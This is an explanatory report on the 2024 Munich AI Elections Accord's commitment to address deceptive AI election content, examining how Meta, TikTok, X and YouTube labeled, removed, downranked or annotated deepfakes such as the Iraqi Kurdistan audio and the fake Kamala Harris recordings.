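# How signatories of the 2024 Munich AI elections accord responded to deceptive AI content they detected

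## What the accord asked companies to do with content they detected

The Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections is a voluntary agreement in which technology companies promised to act against AI fakes of candidates and AI-made falsehoods about how to vote. Twenty companies signed it at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. More than four billion people in over 40 countries were voting that year, according to the conference's *The launch of the AI Elections Accord* (2024). In January, Democrats in New Hampshire had already received phone calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. Before Slovakia's election the previous September, a fake recording had portrayed a leading candidate claiming to rig the vote.

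The first signatories included makers of AI tools (OpenAI, Anthropic and the voice-cloning firm ElevenLabs), owners of platforms where people post content (Meta, Google, TikTok, Snap, LinkedIn and X) and a few others, such as the chip designer Arm. Gen, GitHub, Intuit, LG AI Research, NetApp, TrueMedia and ZEFR joined later, bringing the number of signatories listed on the Munich Security Conference's accord page to 27.

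The signatories made eight commitments, to run "through 2024". Most concern building safer tools, finding fakes, sharing information and educating the public. Commitment 4 concerns what a platform does with a fake after finding it.

### What counted as deceptive AI election content

*A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (AI Elections Accord, 2024) limits its commitments to "Deceptive AI Election Content". This means AI-made images, sound or video that are "convincing" and that either "deceptively" misrepresent how candidates, election officials or "other key stakeholders" look, sound or act, or misinform voters about the time, place or lawful method of voting.

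The word "convincing" in the accord's definition excludes content such as an AI picture of a candidate riding a dinosaur. "Deceptively" is harder to apply. Before Indonesia's election, a party leader shared a video that cloned the face and voice of the dead dictator Suharto, and his post on X disclosed the use of AI. The accord's opening paragraphs warn of "intentional and undisclosed" fakes, which suggests that disclosed ones are not covered, but the definition does not specify this. It also does not explain who counts as a key stakeholder.

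The accord does not cover text, whether an AI-written article that makes up claims about a candidate or a typed post with the wrong polling date. The Brennan Center (2024), a US law and policy institute, objected to this gap because people had already used chatbots to spread election misinformation. The accord also leaves out fakes made without AI, such as a misleadingly recut video. The signatories acknowledged that these "cheapfakes" can serve the same purposes but made no specific promise about them. They also exempted AI models meant for research or mainly for business customers, an exemption that matters more to developers than to social networks.

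The same lie can therefore fall inside or outside the accord, depending on whether it was made with AI. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues instead that platforms should apply their rules for harmful human-made content to AI content too.

### The wording of Commitment 4

In Commitment 4, the companies committed to "seeking to appropriately address Deceptive AI Election Content we detect". The words "seeking to" make this a promise to try, so a company that tries and fails has still kept it.

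The commitment depends mostly on the word "appropriately," which the accord does not define. The closest it comes is in its general goals, which mention "swift and proportionate responses" to incidents but give no numerical standard for either term. "Swift" presumably means sooner than the usual moderation queue, and "proportionate" suggests that a fake that could stop people from voting calls for a stronger response than one that only flatters a candidate.

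Because the wording is "we detect," companies promised to address only the deceptive AI content they find themselves. Commitment 3, on detection, is only a promise to seek to detect such content, so a company that searches less has less to address.

The content must also be on the company's own platform and intended for the public. Commitment 4 therefore excludes private messages, and it doesn't apply to Arm, which runs no such platform. The Biden imitation, the best-known fake of that winter, went out by telephone, so only copies that people posted online could have come under Commitment 4.

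Under the accord, any action a company takes should be consistent with "principles of free expression and safety". These principles conflict in the hard cases, and the text gives neither priority.

The accord gives two examples of what an appropriate response "may include": adopting and publishing policies, and working to provide context on realistic AI content "so it is clear it has been AI-generated or manipulated". In practice, that context is a label about how the content was made. The label would go on harmless AI images as well as deceptive ones, and it would not tell viewers whether the claim in an image is true. The accord states that these examples are not exhaustive, but they do not include removal or downranking (showing a post to fewer people).

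The firmest wording in the commitment is about protecting speech. Platform operators "will pay attention to context" when they choose a response, taking special care to protect satire, art, documentaries, teaching material and political expression. The exception for political expression is much wider than the familiar one for satire, since nearly every fake of a candidate is political expression of some kind. A company could cite that exception to leave a clip up, or cite "safety" to take it down.

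Microsoft took the second course. Its vice chair and president, Brad Smith, wrote in *Meeting the moment* (2024), published on the day of the signing, that free expression should not protect such fakes. He said the company would "remove and ban" them from LinkedIn and its gaming network, with a quick appeals process for mistakes. Commitment 4 did not oblige other signatories to adopt Microsoft's policy or any other particular response. The text sets no deadline for responding and no threshold, such as a number of views, above which a company must do more. It also includes no measure that outsiders could use to tell a good response from a poor one. A year later, Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* (2025) listed the lack of concrete benchmarks among the accord's shortcomings.

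### Four possible responses

A platform that finds a fake can label it, remove it, downrank it, attach a context note, or combine these measures. *A dual typology of social media interventions and deterrence mechanisms against misinformation* (Karami, 2025) sorts such measures by their purpose and by how noticeable they are to users. Both matter here, because outsiders cannot check a response they cannot see.

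**A label** leaves the post in place and adds a notice that it was made or altered with AI. To label posts at scale, a platform needs some signal in the file, and much of the industry was settling on Content Credentials, a standard form of data from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The data are attached to a file and record how someone made it and whether they used AI. A cryptographic hash, which works as a fingerprint of the file, and a digital signature protect the record against tampering, but they do not stop anyone from removing it. Microsoft conceded this at the launch and recommended invisible watermarks as a supplement. The Brennan Center called the C2PA mark "trivially easy to remove".

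Labels make people more sceptical. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans posts with misleading AI images, and every label they tried lowered belief in the post's claim. However, a plain "AI-generated" label barely changed how likely people said they were to share the post. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested a stronger warning in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. They showed people a deepfake of an invented official admitting to a bribe, then asked whether he was guilty, on a scale from −3 to +3. The average answer was 2.14 without a warning and 0.62 with a specific warning that the video was fake. That was still well above the −0.29 of a control group that could not hear the confession. The fictional set-up may account for some of that gap, but the result does not suggest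 that a label fully removes a fake's effect.

Putting warnings on only some items also makes people find the rest more credible, according to earlier research cited in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). A platform that labels only half the fakes may therefore make the other half more believable.

**Removal** takes the post, or the account behind it, off the platform. It is the only response that ends all further viewing there, and it works best early. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) simulated the removal of illegal content. Removal cut the content's spread by roughly 95% or more when the average delay was under nine hours, but by only about 60% when it was a day. Election fakes may spread differently, though there is little reason to think they spread more slowly. Removal may also change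 what the person posts later. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, describe an earlier Facebook study in which people who were notified that their comments had been taken down became less likely to post similar ones.

Removing faked clips can limit speech, because a faked clip can carry a real political message. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* argues that a platform that orders such clips removed frustrates the user's interest in making the point. Mistakenly removing a clip also does more harm than mistakenly labeling it, and removal doesn't tell people who have already seen a fake that it was fake.

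**Downranking** leaves the post up but shows it to fewer people in feeds and recommendations. *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022) sets out the distinction that defenders of downranking draw between a right to publish and a right to reach an audience. In two trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users, Grüning and Katsaros found that hiding offensive comments after users had reported them cut views by 12%, while using software to score posts as they went up cut views of offensive posts by 95%. Neither trial changed how people behaved on the site. Platforms usually downrank posts without telling the author or the viewer, so anyone who still comes across the fake gets no warning. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's own reports, such as Facebook's 2018 claim that downranking cut future views of posts rated false by more than 80%.

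**A context note** adds an explanation or correction to the post. It is the only one of the four that can tell readers what is true, and it doesn't silence anyone. But notes often come too late. On X, users write them through Community Notes, and a note appears only once raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated that a note cut later reposts by 46.1% but total reposts by only 11.6%, because most of the sharing had already happened. Notes that took more than 47 hours to appear made almost no difference to the total. AI fakes seem to wait longer for notes than most posts do. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, found a median of over 11 hours before anyone even proposed a note on them.

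### One fake, four responses

Suppose that two days before a Tuesday election, an account posts a short audio clip in which an AI clone of a candidate's voice tells her supporters that officials have moved the vote to Wednesday. The clip meets the accord's definition because it is convincing AI-generated audio that fakes a candidate's voice and gives a false voting date, though either deception would be enough. The accord would not apply if the account typed the same message or hired a human impressionist to record it, even though the false date would be just as harmful.

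Listeners would learn from a label that the voice is synthetic, but not that the date is wrong, and a campaign might well use a synthetic voice to announce the right date. Removing the clip within a few hours would protect most people who had not yet heard it, but those who had would still be planning to vote on Wednesday. Downranking would reduce the clip's audience without correcting the date for those who heard it. A context note could state that voting is on Tuesday, but at the pace measured on X, it might well appear after much of the sharing was over. The sensible course is probably to remove the clip and issue a correction for those who had heard it.

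Any of the four responses would still fit the words of Commitment 4. A company that attached a label on Monday night could say that it had sought to address the clip appropriately, and nothing in the text would contradict that. Any stricter duty came from elsewhere, such as Meta's existing rule to remove misinformation about voting dates, whether or not AI was involved.

### Reactions at the signing

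Reporters noticed on the first day that the accord's commitments were loose. In *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, O'Brien and Swenson (2024) wrote for the Associated Press that the companies "aren't committing to ban or remove deepfakes", and suggested that the vagueness had probably helped attract so many of them. X's signature was one of the day's biggest surprises, since Elon Musk had sharply cut its moderation teams. In *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections*, Bond (2024) wrote for NPR that the accord did not specify any enforcement and largely described work already under way. She linked the preference for labels over removal to the industry's reluctance to police political content after critics on the right had campaigned in Congress and the courts against platforms' handling of election falsehoods.

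Advocacy groups wanted more. Free Press' *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* (2024) called for human review of moderation decisions and for details of how companies label and downrank AI content. Public Citizen's *Tech Accord Will Help Protect Elections from AI* welcomed the companies' promise to police themselves but said laws were still necessary. The Brennan Center later called the pledges "entirely unenforceable". It also said the companies had committed to remove deceptive content "when needed", which goes further than Commitment 4.

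The companies answered that a common rule would not have suited them all. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told the Associated Press that each company "quite rightly has its own set of content policies" and that the accord was not meant as a "straitjacket". The Brussels think tank Bruegel made a more practical version of this argument in *Tech firms’ promise to fight election fakes is a good start* (2024). It accepted that the criticisms were valid but thought them beside the point, because nobody had a complete solution, a mandatory scheme could not have been ready before that year's elections, and some signatories had far more staff and tools than others.

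This is a good reason not to hold a chip designer and a video platform to the same rule, but a weaker reason to let two large social networks treat the same clip differently. It also does not explain why the companies could not at least have agreed on how fast to act. Mark Warner, who chaired the US Senate's intelligence committee, had applauded the accord in Munich, but in May 2024 he wrote to the signatories for more detail. He called the commitments "high-level" and asked each company what it was actually doing, including whether it labeled other people's content that it judged to be AI-generated (Senator Warner's office, 2024).

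## Meta: labels, lower ranking and limited removal

In its reply to Warner on 11 June 2024, Meta (2024) said that it labeled AI content from its users and would normally leave such content up so that it could add the label. Meta was then retiring an older rule under which it removed certain AI videos outright, a change prompted by a case involving a video that was not made with AI.

### From removal to labels

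In May 2023 a Facebook user posted an edited seven-second clip of President Biden with his adult granddaughter. In the original footage, from the 2022 midterm elections, he places an "I Voted" sticker above her chest, following her instruction, and kisses her cheek. The edited clip looped the moment of contact so that he seemed to be touching her inappropriately, and the caption called him a paedophile. Another user reported the post and, when Meta left it up, appealed to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts but only has to respond to its wider recommendations.

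Axios' *Oversight board urges Meta to revise its policy on manipulated media* (2024) reported on 5 February, eleven days before the accord, that the Oversight Board had let an edited video of Biden stay up. Meta's rule applied only to AI-made video that showed people saying words they had not said. The Biden clip was edited without AI and showed an act rather than speech. But the Board called the rule "incoherent", since most phones can edit video and the result may be just as misleading as an AI fake. It asked Meta to extend the rule to audio, faked actions and edits made without AI. It also asked the company to stop removing manipulated media that broke no other rule, and to label every identical copy instead.

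Meta adopted much of this. According to Miguel (2024), a researcher at the non-profit EU DisinfoLab, Meta announced labels for AI images on 6 February, extended the plan to video and audio on 5 April, and was to begin the wider labeling in May. From July it would no longer remove content solely for breaking its manipulated-video rule. The Oversight Board welcomed the new policy in *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy*. Miguel thought it might be a step backward, because Meta's other rules, such as those on harassment and voter interference, might not cover all the harm a fake can do.

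Her worry is fair for one kind of fake. An AI video of a candidate confessing to a crime may break no other rule, so after July Meta could label it but had no clear ground for removing it. Labels are a weaker measure than removal, but Meta could use them on many fakes. The old removal rule applied to few and had never covered audio, the format of both the Biden phone call and the Slovak recording.

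### How a post moved through the system

In October 2024, the most common label Facebook could put on such a confession video was "AI info", originally called "Made with AI". Meta added this label when its software found industry-standard markers in a file, such as the data that image generators embed, or when the uploader disclosed using AI.

However, Meta later told the Board that its automatic detection worked only on still images. For video and audio, the label depended on disclosure by the uploader. Meta required people to disclose realistic video or audio that they had digitally created or altered and said it might penalize those who did not, but someone trying to deceive voters has little reason to comply.

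Meta could also add a more prominent label, which had two versions. The "High Risk" version was for posts that showed reliable signs of digital creation or alteration and were especially likely to seriously mislead people about an important public issue. It read "This content may have been digitally created or altered to seem real". The "High Risk AI" version also required reliable signs of AI, and its text left out "may". People who tried to reshare an image or video with a "High Risk" label could get a warning first, unless it was a Facebook reel or an Instagram story. Somebody at Meta had to examine a post before it could get either version.

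None of these labels lowered a post's ranking or kept it out of recommendations. Meta would do either to the confession video only if it was rated by one of the company's fact-checking partners, nearly 100 outside organizations that worked in more than 60 languages. They could rate a post "Altered" if manipulated media risked misleading people about something consequential. They did not have to work out how the fake was made if they could debunk it another way. Meta then showed the post, and any near-identical copies it detected, lower in Facebook's Feed. On Instagram it filtered the post out of Explore, where users browse recommended content, and made it less prominent in feed and stories. Meta told Warner that this "significantly" reduced the number of people who saw a post, but gave no figure.

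Meta removed a post only if it broke one of its other rules, which applied whether or not AI was involved. A cloned voice giving the wrong election day would break the rule on voter interference. The confession video would probably stay up, with a label if Meta's staff noticed it and a lower ranking if a fact-checker reviewed it.

Politicians' own posts may have been exempt from fact-checking. Facebook announced in 2019 that it would not send politicians' statements to its fact-checkers. Meta's letter to Warner describes the fact-checking program at some length but does not mention this exemption, so the letter does not show whether it still applied in 2024. If it did, a candidate's post containing a fake of a rival could have been labeled but might have avoided the rating that lowers a post's ranking.

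### Stricter rules for political ads

Meta had a separate policy for paid content, which it announced in November 2023 and applied from January 2024. Advertisers had to disclose realistic fakes made with AI or other digital tools in ads about elections, politics or social issues. The rule covered false depictions of what real people had said or done, invented people or events, and altered footage of real events. Minor edits such as resizing or sharpening an image were exempt, according to Fortune (2023).

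When an advertiser disclosed a fake, Meta added a notice to the ad and kept a record in its public Ad Library for seven years. In the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024), which collects the signatories' own accounts of their work up to September, Meta said it rejected ads whose makers failed to disclose fakes and might penalize repeat offenders. These sanctions were firmer than any it promised for ordinary posts. Meta still had to notice an undisclosed fake to apply them, though ads at least go through a review.

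### Gaps in the labels

Even for still images, the labels were easy to avoid. Meta conceded to Warner that it could not yet identify all AI content and that people could remove or obscure the invisible markers. Someone set on deceiving voters could therefore often avoid the label that a cooperative user of a mainstream image generator would get.

Meta then made some of the labels harder to see. In September 2024, weeks before the US election, it moved the "AI info" label into the post's menu for content that had only been edited with AI tools. Content made entirely with AI kept the visible label. The change makes sense for harmless edits, such as removing a speck of dust, but an edited photograph of a real event can mislead people at least as well as an invented one. In February, the Board had criticized Meta for basing its policy on how people made a fake rather than on the harm it could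 do, and Meta repeated that mistake when it moved the label.

### The alleged audio call in Iraqi Kurdistan

The Oversight Board's *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan* describes the case that best shows how the system worked in an election. In October 2024, less than two weeks before the region's parliamentary elections, a media outlet affiliated with the Kurdistan Democratic Party (KDP) posted a two-minute audio clip to its roughly four million Facebook followers. The caption presented the clip as a recorded conversation between Bafel and Qubad Talabani, brothers in the rival Patriotic Union of Kurdistan (PUK), about their "sinister plans" to rig the vote. One speaker says the PUK is guaranteed at least 30 seats but must "get rid" of 11 seats that the KDP has been using to its advantage. The other agrees and stresses that the win must look legitimate.

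A user reported the post on the day it went up, and Meta closed the report automatically. Meta's system for spotting posts that may go viral also flagged it, but Meta closed that review too because the post was not spreading fast enough. A second user reported the post and lost an appeal, which Meta decided using a software score. That user then took the case to the Oversight Board. The post drew about 200,000 views.

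A day after that user appealed to the Board, Meta found the same audio in three other posts, on the outlet's Facebook and Instagram pages and on the KDP's page. Together, the three posts had more than 1.5 million views. Meta asked a news organization and one of its "Trusted Partners", a network of civil society groups and researchers, whether the audio was real. They pointed to stilted dialogue, disjointed background sound and the results of AI detection tools. Meta put "High Risk" labels on the posts it had sent for assessment but did not label the reported one.

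Meta said that some copies might come from people debunking or condemning the audio, and that labeling those would confuse users. The Board found no evidence for this and called the uneven labeling "incoherent and unjustifiable". After the Biden decision, Meta had committed to labeling every identical copy of manipulated media. The Board also warned that labeling only some copies could make the others look trustworthy, as the research on selective warnings would predict. Meta's worry about debunkers also seems weak, since a notice that the audio may be fake would support a debunker's point, and the reported post was plainly not debunking the audio.

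Gaps in Kurdish-language support made the problem worse. Facebook offers its app in Sorani Kurdish, but Meta had not translated its labels into that language. Meta also had no Kurdish-language fact-checkers available during the election, so there was effectively no fact-checking step that could have lowered the post's ranking. The Board agreed that removing the post would have gone too far, and ordered a "High Risk" label. Its decision came in June 2025, eight months after the election, in which the KDP won the most seats and the PUK came second.

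The case matters for Commitment 4, which covered only content that a company had detected. Meta often had the excuse that it had missed a fake, but in this case its staff had found the audio, obtained outside assessments and approved a label, and still left a copy from the same outlet unlabeled.

Meta replied in *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan* (2025) that it was implementing both of the Board's recommendations in part. It had changed its internal guidance so that a "High Risk" label would also go on identical copies, except where someone had shared the content to condemn or debunk it. That fixes the main fault, at least for exact duplicates. Meta said its labels were available in over 70 languages but not in every language its apps support, and it promised only to explore adding the rest.

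### Meta's figures for 2024

In Meta's own review, *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*, Clegg (2024) wrote that the AI deception people feared had not occurred to any significant extent and that Meta's existing policies had been sufficient. In the major elections he listed, AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation. Meta's image generator blocked 590,000 requests for pictures of Trump, Vance, Harris, Walz and Biden in the month before the US election. Over the year, the company took down around 20 new covert influence operations.

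The 1% figure is a share of fact-checkers' ratings. It does not measure how many people saw the fakes, and it leaves out anything fact-checkers did not review. Iraq was not among the elections Clegg listed, and without Kurdish-language fact-checkers the Talabani audio had little chance of being rated anyway. The figure does suggest that AI fakes were a small part of fact-checkers' output in some of the world's largest elections.

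The other two numbers have less to do with how Meta treated deceptive posts. Meta's own tool never made the pictures in the 590,000 refused requests, many of which may have been jokes. Meta took down the influence operations because of how their accounts behaved, whether or not they used AI. Clegg did not report the numbers an outsider would need to judge whether Meta responded appropriately: how many election posts it labeled, how many got a "High Risk" label, how many it removed for breaking other rules, and how long any of this took.

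### What survived after 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, a system similar to X's. For American users, this removed the step that had lowered the ranking of debunked fakes, because a note does not reduce a post's distribution. Meta continued to work with fact-checkers in other countries. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* describes how this difference affected a manipulated protest video about the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte. Meta's systems flagged the video as possible misinformation but reduced its visibility only for users outside the United States. Fact-checkers never reviewed that copy because they had too many posts in the queue.

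The rest of the 2024 system is still largely in place. Meta uses its "AI info" and "High Risk" labels and removes content that breaks other rules. Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* requires advertisers to disclose realistic AI content. For the 2026 US midterms, Meta kept its ban on new political ads just before election day and made Community Notes central to its plans, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Meta Will Continue Banning New Political Ads Before Election Day*.

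Now that Meta has ended ranking cuts in the United States, more depends on its labels, and it has been reluctant to use the prominent ones. It put no label on an AI-generated video of Péter Magyar, then Hungary's main opposition leader, raging about campaign robocalls. According to Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* (2026), the company thought the video was meant as comedy and was unlikely to deceive. That is a reasonable reading of an eight-second clip, although a European network of fact-checkers, EFCSN (2026), used the case to argue that Meta's threshold for labeling was too high. The Board never ruled on the case because the user deleted the post.

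In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), Meta then gave almost word for word the same reason for not labeling a much nastier video, a deepfake of a Scottish Labour councillor who appeared to excuse rapes by refugees. The councillor had reported the video herself, but no human at Meta reviewed it until the Oversight Board raised the case. On 17 September 2026, the Board ruled in its own *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) that Meta must remove the video as hate speech. A majority added that if the video had not been hate speech, it should have had a "High Risk AI" label. Some members thought that label too restrictive, while others would have removed the video as misinformation because Meta applies so few labels in practice.

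The Board had made a similar complaint in March 2026 about an AI video of destruction in the Israeli city of Haifa. In *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, the Board found that video labeling still depended on self-disclosure or on rare reviews by Meta's policy staff. It asked for a separate set of rules on AI content and much more frequent "High Risk" labels. Meta declined to write the separate rules and said it was still assessing whether more frequent labels were feasible, according to *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* by the Board's co-chair Khaled Mansour.

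On 17 August 2026, nineteen members of the House of Representatives raised the same gap in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, calling Meta's approach to the midterms inadequate (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2026). They noted that Meta's published election policies dealt largely with paid ads. They asked which rules applied to deepfakes of candidates in ordinary posts, and how long Meta took on average to remove such content from each of its platforms. They also asked how Meta's election staffing and budget compared with 2020 and 2024, and how much misinformation Community Notes had flagged compared with the fact-checkers they replaced. They gave Meta until 18 September to reply.

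## Fake Kamala Harris recordings on TikTok, X and YouTube in July 2024

On 21 July 2024 President Biden withdrew from the presidential race and endorsed his vice president, Kamala Harris. Within a week, two fake recordings of her had drawn millions of views. One, a clip from 2023 that resurfaced the day Biden withdrew, seems to show her slurring her words in a nonsensical speech. The other, a mock campaign ad first posted on 26 July, uses a clone of her voice to insult Biden and Harris herself.

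TikTok removed the slurred speech. X left the mock ad up without a label, and YouTube put its AI notice where few viewers would look. TikTok, X and Google, which owns YouTube, had all signed the accord. However, TikTok removed a different recording from the one that X and YouTube kept, and the mock ad could much more plausibly be called satire.

### The slurred speech on TikTok

In the slurred clip, Harris appears to say "Today is today and yesterday was today yesterday" over footage of a speech she gave at Howard University in 2023. *Fake Harris audio spreads like wildfire on TikTok after Biden’s announcement* (Little, 2024), published by the watchdog group Media Matters, reported that more than 2,300 TikTok posts were using the audio as a background sound, including one video with over 4.1 million views. TikTok removed the audio on 22 July, the day the article came out, and said it was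 "actively and aggressively removing this content which violates our rules".

The statement Little quoted did not name the rule. TikTok said in the AI Elections Accord's progress update that it required creators to label realistic AI content and banned misleading AI content that falsely showed a public figure being degraded or harassed, or giving or receiving a political endorsement. It said it also had an older policy against misleading manipulated media and did not accept political ads.

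The older policy probably fits the slurred clip best, because the voice may not have been AI at all. Full Fact's *Viral video of Kamala Harris uses impressionist’s audio* traced the voice to an impressionist and suggested that AI might only have matched Harris's lips to the sound. Lee (2024), in *FAKE Video Shows Kamala Harris Saying 'Today Is Today'*, reported that two AI-detection tools had found substantial manipulation of the video, which is consistent with this. If Full Fact is right, the audio that spread on TikTok was outside the accord, which does not cover human impressions. TikTok still removed it, which was sensible because the impression would have misled listeners as much as a voice clone.

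Fact-checkers had debunked the clip in 2023, but TikTok seems to have acted only after a watchdog publicized the problem.

The slurred clip also allows a fairer comparison between platforms because it spread on several. It drew more than 2 million views on X after Biden withdrew, according to 10TV's *Viral video of Vice President Kamala Harris saying ‘today is today’*. In September, Frances-Wright and Meyer (2024), in *Platforms fail to label and remove AI-generated and manipulated election content*, reported finding it on X, Instagram and YouTube. They also searched TikTok but did not list it among the platforms where they found the clip. Several of the X posts had no label, and the oldest dated from May 2023.

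### The mock campaign ad on X

Christopher Kohls, a conservative YouTuber known as Mr Reagan, made the mock ad. He kept much of the footage and the "Harris for President" branding from a real Harris ad, but replaced her narration with an AI clone of her voice. The cloned voice says Biden "finally exposed his senility at the debate" and calls Harris a "diversity hire" who doesn't know the first thing about running the country.

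According to Public Citizen's *Letter to Elon Musk and X*, Kohls posted the video on X at 9:23 a.m. on Friday 26 July, and Elon Musk shared it at 7:11 p.m. Kohls's caption was "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY". Nothing in the video itself identified it as a parody. Musk, who owns X and has its largest following, left out Kohls's caption and wrote only "This is amazing", with a laughing emoji.

Over the weekend, some Community Notes contributors proposed labeling Musk's post as manipulated, according to *A parody ad shared by Elon Musk clones Kamala Harris' voice*, an Associated Press report published by ABC News. By late Sunday, Musk had pinned Kohls's original post to his profile and joked that parody is not a crime. Pinning the original helped only people who visited his profile, not those who saw the video in their feeds. By about noon Eastern time on Monday, Musk's post had more than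 129 million views and still had no label or note.

### Testing Musk's post against X's rule

Seven weeks before Musk's post, X had explained its rule on manipulated media to Senator Warner. Fernández (2024), X's head of government affairs for the US and Canada, wrote that X prohibited media that were significantly and deceptively altered, or that were shared deceptively or with false context. The rule applied only if the media were also likely to cause widespread confusion on public issues, affect public safety or cause serious harm. X's published policy exempted memes and satire unless they caused "significant confusion about the authenticity of the media".

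Two experts confirmed to the Associated Press that AI had generated much of the mock ad's audio, and Kohls said so himself. It is less clear whether the alteration was deceptive, because he had called the ad a parody from the start.

Musk's way of sharing the video looks worse than Kohls's, because Musk left out the one word that told viewers what they were watching. Public Citizen argued that even Kohls's caption was not enough, because the disclosure was in the post and not in the video. Musk's repost, less than ten hours later, showed how easily the video could be shared without the disclosure.

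Confusion is the hardest criterion to judge. Public Citizen pointed out that the most exaggerated lines come late in the video, when fewer people are watching, and that the fake repeated what Harris's opponents were already saying about her. Nobody measured how many viewers were fooled, but if they accounted for even 1% of views, that would be more than a million views.

Musk's post therefore probably broke the rule, though not so clearly that X had to remove it. Public Citizen wanted removal, which X reserved for "high-severity" violations. Failing that, it asked X to label the video, reduce its visibility and turn off likes and reposts. X should at least have labeled the video, because Fernández had told Warner that X would put visible labels on deepfakes once a credible source had debunked them, and the Associated Press had debunked this one by Monday.

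X did use such a label about a week later. In early August, Donald Trump shared a doctored video of Harris speaking about Americans freed from prison in Russia, and an account that copies his posts posted it on X. About a day after a reporter asked about it, X labeled the video "manipulated media" and left it up, according to Mother Jones' *Elon Musk’s X Is Under Scrutiny for Disinformation Targeting Kamala Harris*. That video had around 764,000 views, while Musk's post, still unlabeled, had more than 134 million. X's satire exception depended on viewers not being confused, and Musk had made confusion more likely. This weakens the argument X could have made that Kohls's video, unlike the one Trump shared, was exempt as satire.

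### Why no Community Note appeared

A Community Note appears on X only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. X's staff do not choose which notes appear, as Fernández explained. If 900 contributors who usually side with Democrats found a note helpful and 100 who usually side with Republicans did not, the note would probably stay hidden despite 90% approval.

This makes it hard for one political camp to take over the system, but it also lets either camp block a note by withholding its support. The newsletter Indicator described the notes on Musk's post as a "partisan food fight". The two camps are especially unlikely to agree on a fake of a presidential candidate shared by a prominent supporter of her opponent.

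X had a partial solution for copies. Experienced contributors could write a note about an image itself, and X would show it on every post that its software matched to that image. By June 2024, about 3,500 of these notes were appearing on more than 331,000 posts. However, Fernández wrote that the feature supported posts with a single image and that X was still working on extending it to videos. So even an approved note on Musk's post might not have appeared on other copies of the mock ad.

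A note would not have lowered the post's ranking either. Fernández said that X "does not rank posts differently when they are noted", whereas Meta was downranking posts that its fact-checkers had debunked. He cited outside research in which reposts fell by 50% to 61% after a note appeared, and attributed the whole drop to users' own choices. Those percentages exclude reposts made before a note appears, which is why Slaughter and colleagues found a much smaller effect on total reposts.

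X's other figures have a similar weakness, because they cover only the notes that X displayed and do not show how many misleading posts never got one. Fernández reported that in the first four months of 2024 people had seen more than 29,000 notes over 9 billion times. He added that notes had taken a median of five hours to appear in the first days of the Israel-Hamas war.

Indicator cited an analysis of over 1,000 crowd-sourced notes proposed on false claims about the attempted assassination of Trump in July 2024. Only about 9% were displayed, after 15 hours on average. That autumn the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, studied notes on misleading election claims in its report *Rated Not Helpful*. *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), an open letter from Verified Voting and others, 24 organizations in all, cited that study as evidence that such notes had failed to cope with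 election falsehoods. The organizations asked platforms to return to professional fact-checking in the United States.

### YouTube's hidden notice

Kohls also posted the mock ad on YouTube, again as a parody. YouTube required creators to disclose realistic AI content, and in March 2024 it had promised a "prominent label" for videos on sensitive topics such as elections. Its mockup showed the label over the video. But Indicator found that viewers of the Harris video could see the disclosure only if they clicked "more" to expand the description.

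Two months later, Google wrote in the AI Elections Accord's progress update that YouTube "displays a more prominent label on the video player" for election-related content. YouTube's systems may not have classed the mock ad as election content, though that would be odd for a video that looks like a campaign ad and has the candidate's name in its title.

YouTube's failure to put the label where it had promised was a smaller failure than X's, because Kohls's own parody notice was still attached, but it is harder to excuse. YouTube did not need to detect anything, because the video carried that notice and Kohls had been open about using AI. It also did not need to decide whether the video was satire, because its promise covered election content in general.

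### Was the mock ad satire or deception?

The accord asked companies to take special care with satire, so it matters whether viewers could tell that the mock ad was a joke. Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's co-president, told the Associated Press (AP) that most people would believe it was real. His evidence was thin and not quite consistent. In his letter to X, he called the cloned voice indistinguishable or nearly indistinguishable from Harris's own, while he told the AP that "the quality isn't great, but it's good enough".

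Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the voice was very good but that most people would not believe it was Harris's. He still saw a danger because the words were more powerful in her voice. Platformer's *Welcome to the shitpost election* found it "fairly self-evident" that the video was a parody, but added that people who share such jokes don't mind if others believe them. Indicator doubted that anyone fooled by the video would have paid attention to a warning label. Kohls himself argued that the video was obviously a parody with or without a label.

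The sceptics are probably right about most American viewers, because few campaigns would have their candidate call herself a diversity hire. But the joke may not be obvious to viewers elsewhere. On 8 August, Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【錯誤】網傳「民主黨總統提名人賀錦麗的競選影片」?* (2024) rated as false a Chinese-language claim that the video was Harris's official campaign ad. It noted that the video had spread quickly after Musk shared it.

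A short notice on Musk's post saying that the voice was AI-generated would have solved most of this problem. It would have preserved the joke and restored information that Kohls had chosen to give. Removing the video would have been much harder to reconcile with the accord's protection of satire.

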